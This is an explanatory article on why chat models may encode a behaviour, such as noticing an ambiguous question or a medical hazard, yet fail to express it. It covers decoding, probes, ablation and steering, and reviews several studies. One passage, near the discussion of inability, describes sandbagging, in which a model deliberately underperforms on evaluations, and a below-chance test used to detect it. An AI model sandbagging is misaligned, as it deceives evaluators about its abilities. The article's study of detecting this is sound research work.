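# Why desired behaviours can be present in a chat model yet fail to appear in its output

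## How a chat model arrives at a reply

A chat model is a large language model (a neural network that produces text) that its developer has trained further to reply to people's messages. The best-known examples are the systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such models often have abilities that would help a user but do not appear in their replies. For instance, a model may be able to spot an unclear question and still not ask what the user meant.

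Suppose a user asks a chat model, "Who played Annie?" The musical has been on screen several times with a different actress each time, so the answer depends on the version. The model immediately replies that Aileen Quinn played Annie, which is right for the 1982 film. When the user then asks whether the question was ambiguous, the model says yes and mentions the 1999 and 2014 versions. Su and Cardie (2026) use this question as an example in *Knowing but Not Showing*. Most of the ten older models they tested behaved in roughly this way when asked to answer a question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous.

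The model could tell that the question had more than one answer. Why did its first reply not show it?

One way to explain why a chat model can have a desired behaviour but not show it is that several ways of replying compete at once, and the user sees only the one that wins.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token from the text so far, adds that token to the text, and uses the longer text to predict the one after (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply. This procedure never compares a complete direct answer with a complete clarifying question to pick the better one. The network may well prepare for later words while it computes earlier ones, but it still outputs one token at a time, so any choice between two replies happens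 at the tokens where they differ.

At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The program that runs the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

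Suppose the reply to "Who played Annie?" is about to begin, and pretend that only two tokens have any chance. "Aileen" starts a direct answer and "Which" starts a clarifying question. Give them invented logits of 5 and 3. At a temperature of 1 the direct answer has a probability of about 88% and the question about 12%. Only the difference between the logits matters here, since dividing one probability by the other leaves

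p(Aileen) / p(Which) = exp((5 − 3)/T)

and adding the same amount to both logits would change nothing. A lower temperature stretches the difference. At 0.5 the direct answer rises to about 98%, while at 2 it falls to about 73%.

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random, which is what the formula approaches as the temperature goes to zero. Under greedy decoding, this model would never produce the question about which version the user meant, even if the logits were 5 and 4.99. A reply therefore shows which continuation was chosen but not how close the alternatives were, so a clarifying question that never appears may have been a close second or far behind.

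Users of the leading commercial models mostly cannot inspect how a reply was produced. According to *Reasoning*, a documentation page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects requests that set a temperature or ask for token probabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers not to set a temperature. Researchers who want to measure logits therefore rely heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

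### Where the logits come from

The network is a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 96. For each token in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The list begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. In simplified form:

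final state = code for the token + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer

A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's residual stream to another's, so that "river" earlier in a sentence can affect how the network treats "bank". The feed-forward part works on each token's stream separately. The stream at the last token of the user's question can hold information about the whole question. A final step compares that stream with a stored pattern for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits.

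Many components thus write into one stream, from which the model computes one set of logits. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* that computation supporting a behaviour can therefore be active inside the network without the behaviour appearing in the output, because other computation outweighs it. In the Annie case, some components may raise the logit of "Which" while others raise the logit of "Aileen" by more.

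Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, so removing one component also changes what the components after it do. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not assume that the effects they measure for single components add up to the model's output. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete information by reading it from the stream and writing its negative. The additive structure itself needs no experimental support, because engineers build the networks that way.

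### From text predictor to chat model

Nothing so far explains why a model should answer questions at all. That comes from training, which goes in stages.

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes the resulting base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Given "Who played Annie?", a base model might supply a name, carry on with question two of a film quiz, or produce a forum reply asking which Annie, since people write such replies online. The basis for a clarifying question is therefore presumably present before chat training begins.

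Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to produce similar ones. This stage gets the model to answer a message, whereas a base model would continue the text.

Preference training then uses judgements about which of two or more replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank replies, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their rankings. The chat model generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model, and uses a fixed reference model to limit how far the chat model drifts. Both methods make the kind of reply that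 judges prefer more likely relative to the kind they like less.

Many developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers adopted preference training to make models helpful and safe, while they use this further stage to build skill in areas such as mathematics and programming.

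The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained its open model Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller version, with seven billion weights, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run. Its ordinary chat model was then trained on some 2.2 million examples in the supervised stage and around 260,000 preference pairs in DPO. A separate copy of the model exists from each stage, so researchers can compare the copies to see where a behaviour changed.

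The later stages of training can take far less computation than pretraining and still change much of what users see. Türkoğlu collects the figures for InstructGPT, the model with which OpenAI demonstrated RLHF at scale. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (processing speed multiplied by time). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining computation. Yet raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

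The computation figures are consistent with the idea that late training only selects among things the network could already do, but they don't establish it, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain large enough that the model may have learned something new. Determining whether a particular behaviour was present before late training requires testing for it.

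### Thinking tokens

Reasoning models write text for themselves before they write the reply. They produce these thinking tokens as they do any others, one at a time, with each becoming part of the text from which they predict the next. The difference is that thinking tokens go in a separate channel from the answer. The essay *what is reasoning* describes this separation as a convention the model learns in training.

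Users rarely see a model's raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude returns either a summary of its reasoning, written by a different model, or none of it. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens, although a few hundred to tens of thousands of them still take up room in the text the model works from. Gemini returns only the final output by default, with summaries as an option, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

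In late 2026 most leading models work this way by default, and several don't allow thinking to be turned off. Claude Fable 5.2 always has thinking enabled, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning. According to UK AISI's list, thinking also can't be turned off in the current Grok models, and it is on by default in DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models. Mistral's models are the exception, with thinking off until a developer turns it on.

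Even with thinking on, a model may not think about every question. Claude can skip thinking on a simple request, and the GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens for a prompt they treat as easy. A short question with a hidden ambiguity, such as "Who played Annie?", looks easy and may get little or no thinking. If the model does think and notes in its reasoning that there are several Annies, it still has to write a reply, which may or may not mention them.

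### Response tendencies

A response tendency is a model's disposition to reply in a certain way to a class of inputs, such as by answering at once, agreeing with the user, refusing, or asking a question back. A single reply is weak evidence for or against a tendency, because a tendency covers a whole class of inputs. Better evidence is how often the model replies that way across many similar questions, or how probable that reply is each time. A model can have opposing tendencies on the same input. In the invented example, the model tends both to ask and to answer, with a 12% chance of asking and an 88% chance of answering.

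The term "tendency" describes behaviour and does not imply that the network has separate parts for asking and answering. A car that pulls to the left has a tendency in this sense, whether the cause is a soft tyre, a bent axle, the slope of the road or a mixture of these. Mixed causes also appear to be common inside language models, where Zhang and colleagues found components that supported the behaviour under study on some inputs and worked against it on others. Saying that the tendency to answer beat the tendency to ask is a claim about logits and frequencies, and it leaves open whether the model wants anything.

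### Two meanings of "fast"

People often describe the tendency that determines a model's reply as the faster one, as though a direct answer had formed before a clarifying question could. "Faster" can mean two things here.

"Fast" can refer to depth in the network, meaning that a tendency's effect becomes readable in the residual stream after only a few layers. It makes sense to look for such early effects because the output takes shape gradually. *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the residual stream as an accumulation of information about the output, which can be seen with the logit lens. This method reads a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer as if the network stopped there.

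A tendency can also be fast in the sense that it shapes the opening words of the reply, while a slow one affects the text only some sentences in. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the output in the models they studied.

Neither meaning refers to clock time. An ordinary network runs all its layers for every token, so a tendency that is readable at layer 10 of 40 does not make the reply arrive sooner. A reply whose first word is the answer may still reach the user only after a minute of hidden thinking.

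Later layers can cancel what an earlier layer added, and the user will never know it was there. But once a token is in the reply, it stays, and every later token depends on it. After writing "Aileen Quinn", the model can still add "if you mean the 1982 film", but it cannot go back and open with a question.

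## What "present but not expressed" means and how it is tested

The model that answered "Aileen Quinn" agreed afterwards that the question had been ambiguous. It may have detected the ambiguity when it first answered, but its later agreement is limited evidence of that. Only the second question mentioned ambiguity, so the model may not have detected it until then.

A behaviour is expressed when it appears in the reply the user receives. Someone who calls a behaviour present but not expressed could mean any of four things:

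- Obtainable: a different prompt brings the behaviour out.
- Reachable: the behaviour appears in some replies when the model answers the same prompt many times.
- Encoded: a researcher can read the relevant information from the model's internal state.
- Causally active: something inside the network pushes the output towards the behaviour, which a researcher can show by changing it and watching the output.

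A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it is present means little until we know which test it passed.

Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt it to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction, suspecting that a model with a good score lacks the real ability but usually treating a bad score as proof that the ability is missing.

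### Asking in another way

To test whether a behaviour is obtainable, researchers collect inputs that call for it and run each one twice, in separate conversations. One run uses an ordinary prompt and the other a prompt meant to bring the behaviour out. They then compare how often the behaviour appears under each prompt.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) tested this with miraculous solutions, in which a problem goes away through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or no cause at all. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote 150 stories and 150 pieces of practical advice, and none contained such a solution. When separate prompts asked for examples, the three models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials.

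Shigemura takes this as evidence that the models suppress something they have learned. The result supports less than that. The second set of prompts named supernatural intervention and coincidence outright, and asked the models to list examples. Listing a plot device is a different task from choosing it for a story. Miraculous endings are certainly obtainable, but nothing here indicates that any part of the network was pushing towards one while the models wrote their stories. (Shigemura also classified all 300 replies alone and counted doubtful cases as absent.)

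The usual weakness of this method is that the prompt suggests its own answer. The remedy is to include cases where the behaviour would be wrong. Su and Cardie could do so because their dataset, AmbigQA, contains clear questions as well as ambiguous ones, along with 2,460 specific rewrites of its 575 ambiguous questions. If a model calls 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but also 70% of the clear ones, it has mostly learned to say yes when asked about ambiguity.

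The wording of a question can bias a model's answer in a direction that is hard to predict. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether five models do too. Braun reworded questions about legal texts that offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", as yes/no questions. In English, the models gave the answer equivalent to the second option, now "no", between 31% and 203% more often. When the prompt asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant the opposite, four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the original questions. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. A yes/no test of whether a model notices ambiguity could therefore understate the ability as easily as overstate it.

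### Asking many times

A reachable behaviour needs no special prompt. Researchers send the ordinary prompt many times with the temperature above zero and count how often the behaviour turns up. If it has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the invented example where the model had a 12% chance of asking a clarifying question, twenty attempts would produce at least one such question about 92% of the time. If a behaviour never appears in n attempts, its true rate is probably below 3/n. A thousand attempts without a clarifying question would therefore suggest a rate below about 0.3%. The model might still ask one occasionally, but a rate that low makes no practical difference to a user who asks once.

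Given many attempts, a model can succeed by luck. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight models on about 1,700 factual questions each, chosen to be hard to guess, such as who someone married or which company made a product. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21% correctly on average. Among 1,000 further answers sampled for each question, at least one was correct for 44% of the questions. Some of the difference must come from answers that ordinary decoding misses, but some surely comes from guessing. To check for luck in a behaviour like asking a clarifying question, one can also sample replies to clear questions and see whether the model asks just as often.

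Researchers with access to the logits can compute the probability of a particular continuation without sampling. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats these probabilities as the natural way to test a model's competence.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case that supports this view. Researchers can ask a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The comparison often shows a better grasp of grammar than the model's answers do. For longer behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question, the probability of any one wording understates the total probability of the behaviour, because the question can open with "Which", "Do you mean" or "There are several".

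### Reading the internal state

The main tool for showing that information is encoded is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal state. They first collect inputs with known labels, such as ambiguous and clear questions. They run the model on each and record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, before any reply exists. They then fit a formula that predicts the label from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives it as

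ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the recorded state, W and b are weights that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. Finally, they score the probe on inputs it has not seen.

A state may contain thousands of numbers and the training set only a few hundred examples, so a probe can find a pattern in noise. Testing on new inputs and repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels both guard against this. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has already computed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that measures how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity. The survey also warns that a linear probe's failure to find information doesn't prove the information is absent, because it may be stored in a form the probe can't detect.

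Even a well-trained probe may only be detecting information in the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input fixes the internal state, so a probe cannot find information that was absent from the text. It can show that the network has put the information into an accessible form, but researchers need to compare it with classifiers that receive only the text to establish this.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers. They labelled each user request for whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. Probes on four open-weight models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The same models, given the definitions and four worked examples, labelled only 54% to 69% correctly.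 Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent".

However, classifiers that used only the text of the requests, with no access to the models, scored 83% to 86%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached 94%, the best text classifier 86% and the model's own labels 68%. A program that counts words and letter sequences therefore beat the model by 18 points, most of the probe's 26-point lead. This is probably because the probe and the text classifiers learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model saw four. The labelling rules were also partly arbitrary. For example, "find a hotel" counted as changing nothing, even if the user meant to book one.

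The probes picked up information beyond the wording of the requests. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues, such as a question asking for a figure that was already in a report titled "Current Stock". On these requests, probe accuracy fell to around 60%, while the accuracy of the text classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%. Choo and colleagues did not intervene on this information, so it is unknown whether the models use it when they choose a tool.

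A model can encode the right answer to a question yet practically never give it. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. When 1,000 samples failed to produce the right answer, they added it to the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked that added answer above every wrong one. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses", although the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

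The probe in that study had an easier job than the model, because it only had to recognise an answer it was given. Asking the models whether each candidate was true also worked better than ranking candidates by how likely the models were to generate them, so part of the gap is between recognising an answer and producing it. But a model can fail to output an answer it recognises even when that answer is already in the prompt. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value on 74% of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

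The logit lens applies the network's own final step to an intermediate layer. Because this requires no training, the method is unlikely to find patterns that aren't there, but it detects only information that already resembles a next-token prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the residual stream holds a good deal of information that such predictions leave out. The tuned lens, described in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), adds a trained correction at each layer, which brings some of the risk of training a probe.

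None of these methods shows that the model uses the information they detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers change a component or direction to test whether it affects the output. They can measure the effect as a change in how often the behaviour appears or in the margin, which is the logit of the desired continuation minus the logit of its rival.

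Ablation removes something. For a direction v of length one in the residual stream, the calculation is

h ← h − (h · v)v

which deletes whatever part of the state h lies along v. If the behaviour then becomes rarer, the direction was contributing to it. If nothing changes, the direction may be irrelevant, or later layers may have made up for the loss.

In patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, such as an ambiguous question and a clear one, and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other. If the reply changes to match the one from the run that supplied the copy, the copied part carried the difference. The two inputs should differ only in the respect under study, because the copy also brings over every other difference between them.

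Steering adds a direction:

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. This shows what a direction can do, which may not be what it does in ordinary use. A large enough push puts the network into a state that no normal input would produce, and almost any such push changes the output somehow. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size and check that the text remains sensible.

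### Finding the commitment point

Researchers can also intervene on the text by cutting a finished reply after a certain number of tokens and letting the model continue from there many times. They repeat this at successive positions to trace how the chance of each outcome changes as the reply grows. The commitment point is the position after which the outcome rarely changes.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) illustrates the idea with a joke that turned toxic. Continuations from the first few tokens have an average toxicity score near 0. As the starting point moves later in the reply, the average rises to 0.1, then jumps to 0.7 and ends at 1, so the reply went wrong around the jump. The same procedure can find where a clarifying question stops being likely.

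A method that takes less computation looks for tokens where the model's probability was spread over several options, but it often finds places where the choice doesn't matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting probability between "company" and "company's". Sampling continuations avoids that mistake because it measures the outcome, but it takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per position, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a small jump may be noise. Sampling also needs a fixed rule for scoring the outcome. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), for example, scores the kept opening and the new continuation as one answer.

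### Inability and deliberate withholding

If a behaviour fails all four tests, it is reasonable to conclude, provisionally, that the model can't produce it, though someone may still find a prompt that works. Inability differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately suppresses an ability it has demonstrated in order to do badly on an evaluation.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a test that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. When each question has two options, a person who remembers nothing should get about half right. Someone who gets 20 out of 100 is almost certainly recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. However, a score near chance does not rule out an attempt to do badly. When told to underperform, the small language models in the study drifted towards a favoured answer position instead of avoiding the correct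 answer.

Most cases of unexpressed behaviour can be explained without any intention to hide it. Millière and Rathkopf list three ordinary reasons why a competent model may fail: the task may demand an unrelated skill, the model may have too little computation available, or another process may interfere. Their example of interference is a small network trained on a kind of addition. It can develop a general method and still get new problems wrong, because answers it memorised earlier keep affecting the output until further training removes them.

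### The argument from presence

Claims that a behaviour is present but unexpressed usually rest on an argument like this:

1. The model does X in condition A.
2. Conditions A and B call for the same ability.
3. Therefore, when the model fails to do X in condition B, it has the ability and fails to express it.

In the Annie case, condition A is a direct question about ambiguity and condition B is the original question.

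The first premise is an empirical claim that needs more than one success to support it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, and failing one does not disprove it. The model has to do X when X is right and refrain when it is wrong, under more than one wording. For example, a model that labels ambiguous questions correctly but also calls "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" ambiguous has not shown that it can recognise ambiguity.

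The second premise is harder to defend. Asking about ambiguity directs the model to look for it, whereas the original question requires the model to notice the ambiguity unprompted and then treat it as worth interrupting for. Condition A demonstrates "the ability" only if that means telling ambiguous questions from clear ones when asked, rather than noticing ambiguity without a cue.

The conditions may also differ in how much computation they allow. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal processing for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one test, it had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". If a model gets a question right after pages of thinking tokens but wrong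 when it answers at once, the right answer may not have been available to it without the extra computation.

Researchers can strengthen the argument without relying on condition A by giving the model the original question and examining its internal state before it replies. If a probe on that state separates ambiguous questions from clear ones better than a classifier that reads only the text, the model has distinguished them without a cue. The model may still never use that distinction, and only an intervention can test whether it does. Two studies from 2026 used both a probe and an intervention and got very different results.

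### A model that missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and notes and asked them to identify any clinical hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of those (45.1%). A linear probe on the same model's internal state separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

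AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Basu and colleagues subtract the share of hazards caught from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, while the share of hazards caught also depends on how readily the model flags a case. A model that ranked all 400 cases perfectly but flagged only the top tenth would have an AUROC of 100% and catch 28% of the hazards.

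The gap may also be smaller because the program that scored the replies looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better scoring program, Qwen's detection rate rose to 72.9%, but Qwen still missed 39 hazards.

The probe's score may also partly reflect writing style. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier given only each case's source would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored 96% at the first layer tested, where the network has done little processing, which is consistent with this concern.

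Basu and colleagues then tried to turn the encoded information into correct replies. The table gives their results.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching hazard concepts off, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Raising hazard features at layer 14, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
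| Push at layer 22, strength 1, Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | – |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1, Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Push at layer 23, strength 10, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

Steerling-8B is a separate model with a layer of 33,732 named concepts that a researcher can set by hand. Of the settings tried for its hazard concepts, switching them off worked best, but it was no better than switching off random concepts.

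For Qwen, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal state into many separate features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top twenty changed no verdicts. They suggest that later layers compensated, though strengthening the features too little would have produced the same result.

The pushes at layers 22 and 23 followed the direction from the model's average state on missed hazards to its average state on caught ones. At low strength they did no better than chance. At strength 10 the push corrected 19 hazards and lost 4 detections. That looks like a real effect, but the researchers ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5 a random direction had done more harm than good. Even the best push left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. None of the pushes followed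 the direction that separated hazardous cases from harmless ones, so the study doesn't show what pushing along that direction would do.

The logit lens worked less well than the probe here. Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" had an average rank of about 13,000 out of 152,000 tokens at the last layer, even for hazards the model went on to warn about. The lens only shows predictions for the next token, and a warning may not come until the end of a reply.

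### A direction that controls clarifying questions

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied requests that clash mildly with common values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 42 out of 100 with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt and trained a probe to predict what kind of reply would follow.

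The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two kinds of reply so that guessing scores 50%, peaked at 87%. From layer 16 onwards, it beat all 200 repetitions with shuffled labels. To see how much of this accuracy came from the prompts themselves, Jalal-Kamali trained a similar probe on a much smaller Llama model that had not written the replies, and it reached 72%. Some requests are evidently more ambiguous than others, and any decent model's state reflects that. The larger model's state still predicted its own behaviour better.

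Jalal-Kamali next steered the model, using a direction found by subtracting the average state before other replies from the average state before clarifying questions. Jalal-Kamali added this direction at layer 40 while the model answered 50 requests that had not been used to find it.

| Strength of push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

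Jalal-Kamali reports in the paper's summary that injecting the direction moved the behaviour from 0% to 86%. The 0% came with the strongest push against asking and the 86% with the strongest push towards it; with no push, the model asked 40% of the time. The strongest pushes were about as large as the typical state at that layer, and Jalal-Kamali did not inject a random direction for comparison. But the replies stayed fluent, and asking rose steadily across the range, which is hard to explain as general disruption.

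The random control was part of the ablation experiment. Removing the direction from all 80 layers cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. The random removal changed the wording of most replies but had little effect on how often the model asked. This is stronger evidence than the steering result because it shows that the direction contributes to the behaviour even without steering.

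### Reading and causing

Part of the difference between the two studies is that the triage probe predicted a fact about the patient's message, while Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted what the model was about to do. A network may represent many facts about its input that have little bearing on its next reply. A state that predicts the reply is at least a plausible place to look for the reply's causes, though this does not guarantee that they are there. The direction in the triage study that separated caught from missed hazards was also about the model's behaviour, and pushing along it helped only a little.

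*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in one small model, Gemma 2 2B. The model normally puts JSON inside code-block markers. One direction both detected this habit and removed it completely when added at the right strength, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. For questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", a probe separated invented from real names perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the direction between the average states for invented and real names made the model refuse less often. Removing another direction that detected invented names left the next-token prediction essentially unchanged.

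These results suggest two ways a behaviour can go unexpressed. In the Norlandia case, the model separates real from invented names, but the directions that carry the distinction seem to have little helpful influence on the reply. In Jalal-Kamali's study, the tendency to ask does influence the reply, and a modest push makes the model ask more often. Only the second case is a competition in the full sense, and a probe alone can't distinguish the two.

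A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because researchers may have chosen the wrong direction, made too small a change, or changed one layer while others carried the same information. Galeone and colleagues had a much larger effect with a direction that mixed detection with refusal, which raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible-sounding inventions, such as a treaty that never existed.

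Changing the text can also work better than changing the internal state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models that reason before they act. A probe could read from a model's internal state how settled it was on an action, but editing that state did not reliably change what the model chose. Replacing the opening of its written reasoning did, as did inserting a single suggested action.

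## Behaviours that appear only when asked for: clarifying questions and causal caution

The easiest way to get a behaviour from a chat model is to ask for it. Researchers have tried this with clarifying questions and with causal caution, which means not concluding that one thing caused another when the evidence is too weak. Models did far better at both when asked, and the researchers concluded that the models had an ability they were not using, but the data support only a weaker claim.

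### Answering ambiguous questions

Su and Cardie gave their ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. The models answered the questions and, in a separate task, judged them. They did both tasks with and without Wikipedia passages that might help. GPT-5 nano then checked whether each reply from the answering task contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

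Without the passages, eight of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions instead, the models usually did so more than 95% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on about two of the 575.

The study may understate how often the models signal that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie write that in the answering setting the model is asked to answer the question "directly", and a prompt worded like that would discourage clarifying questions. GPT-5 nano also had no label for a reply that names the actresses who played Annie in 1982, 1999 and 2014, so such a reply counted as a plain answer even though it shows the user that the question was ambiguous.

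GPT-5 nano's labels were also sometimes inconsistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to clear questions as containing an answer and none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, yet it labelled only 93.4% as containing an answer and nothing else. By the study's definitions the two figures should match, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

### How much the models recognise

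The argument from presence needs models that can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and these models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 was right about 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but only 48.2% of the clear ones. Its balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, was therefore

(75.5% + 48.2%) / 2 ≈ 61.9%

About 66% of the questions GPT-4.1 labels ambiguous are actually ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of all questions in the set.

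The table gives results for six of the models, without the Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
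| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The average across all ten models was 56%, and Qwen2.5 14B performed close to chance. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. Similarly, GPT-4.1 called 52% of the specific rewrites of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, although each rewrite is supposed to have only one meaning.

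These figures could understate what the models can do. The prompt required a verdict before the explanation, so a model without thinking tokens could not list the possible meanings first. Some of the labels are also doubtful. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and dropped 170 of about 2,000 questions because their annotations conflicted.

Noticing an ambiguity can also take specialist knowledge. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" sounds clear to anyone who doesn't know that Merry Clayton sang it on the record and Lisa Fischer sang it on tour. Baan and colleagues suspect that people would struggle with such questions too.

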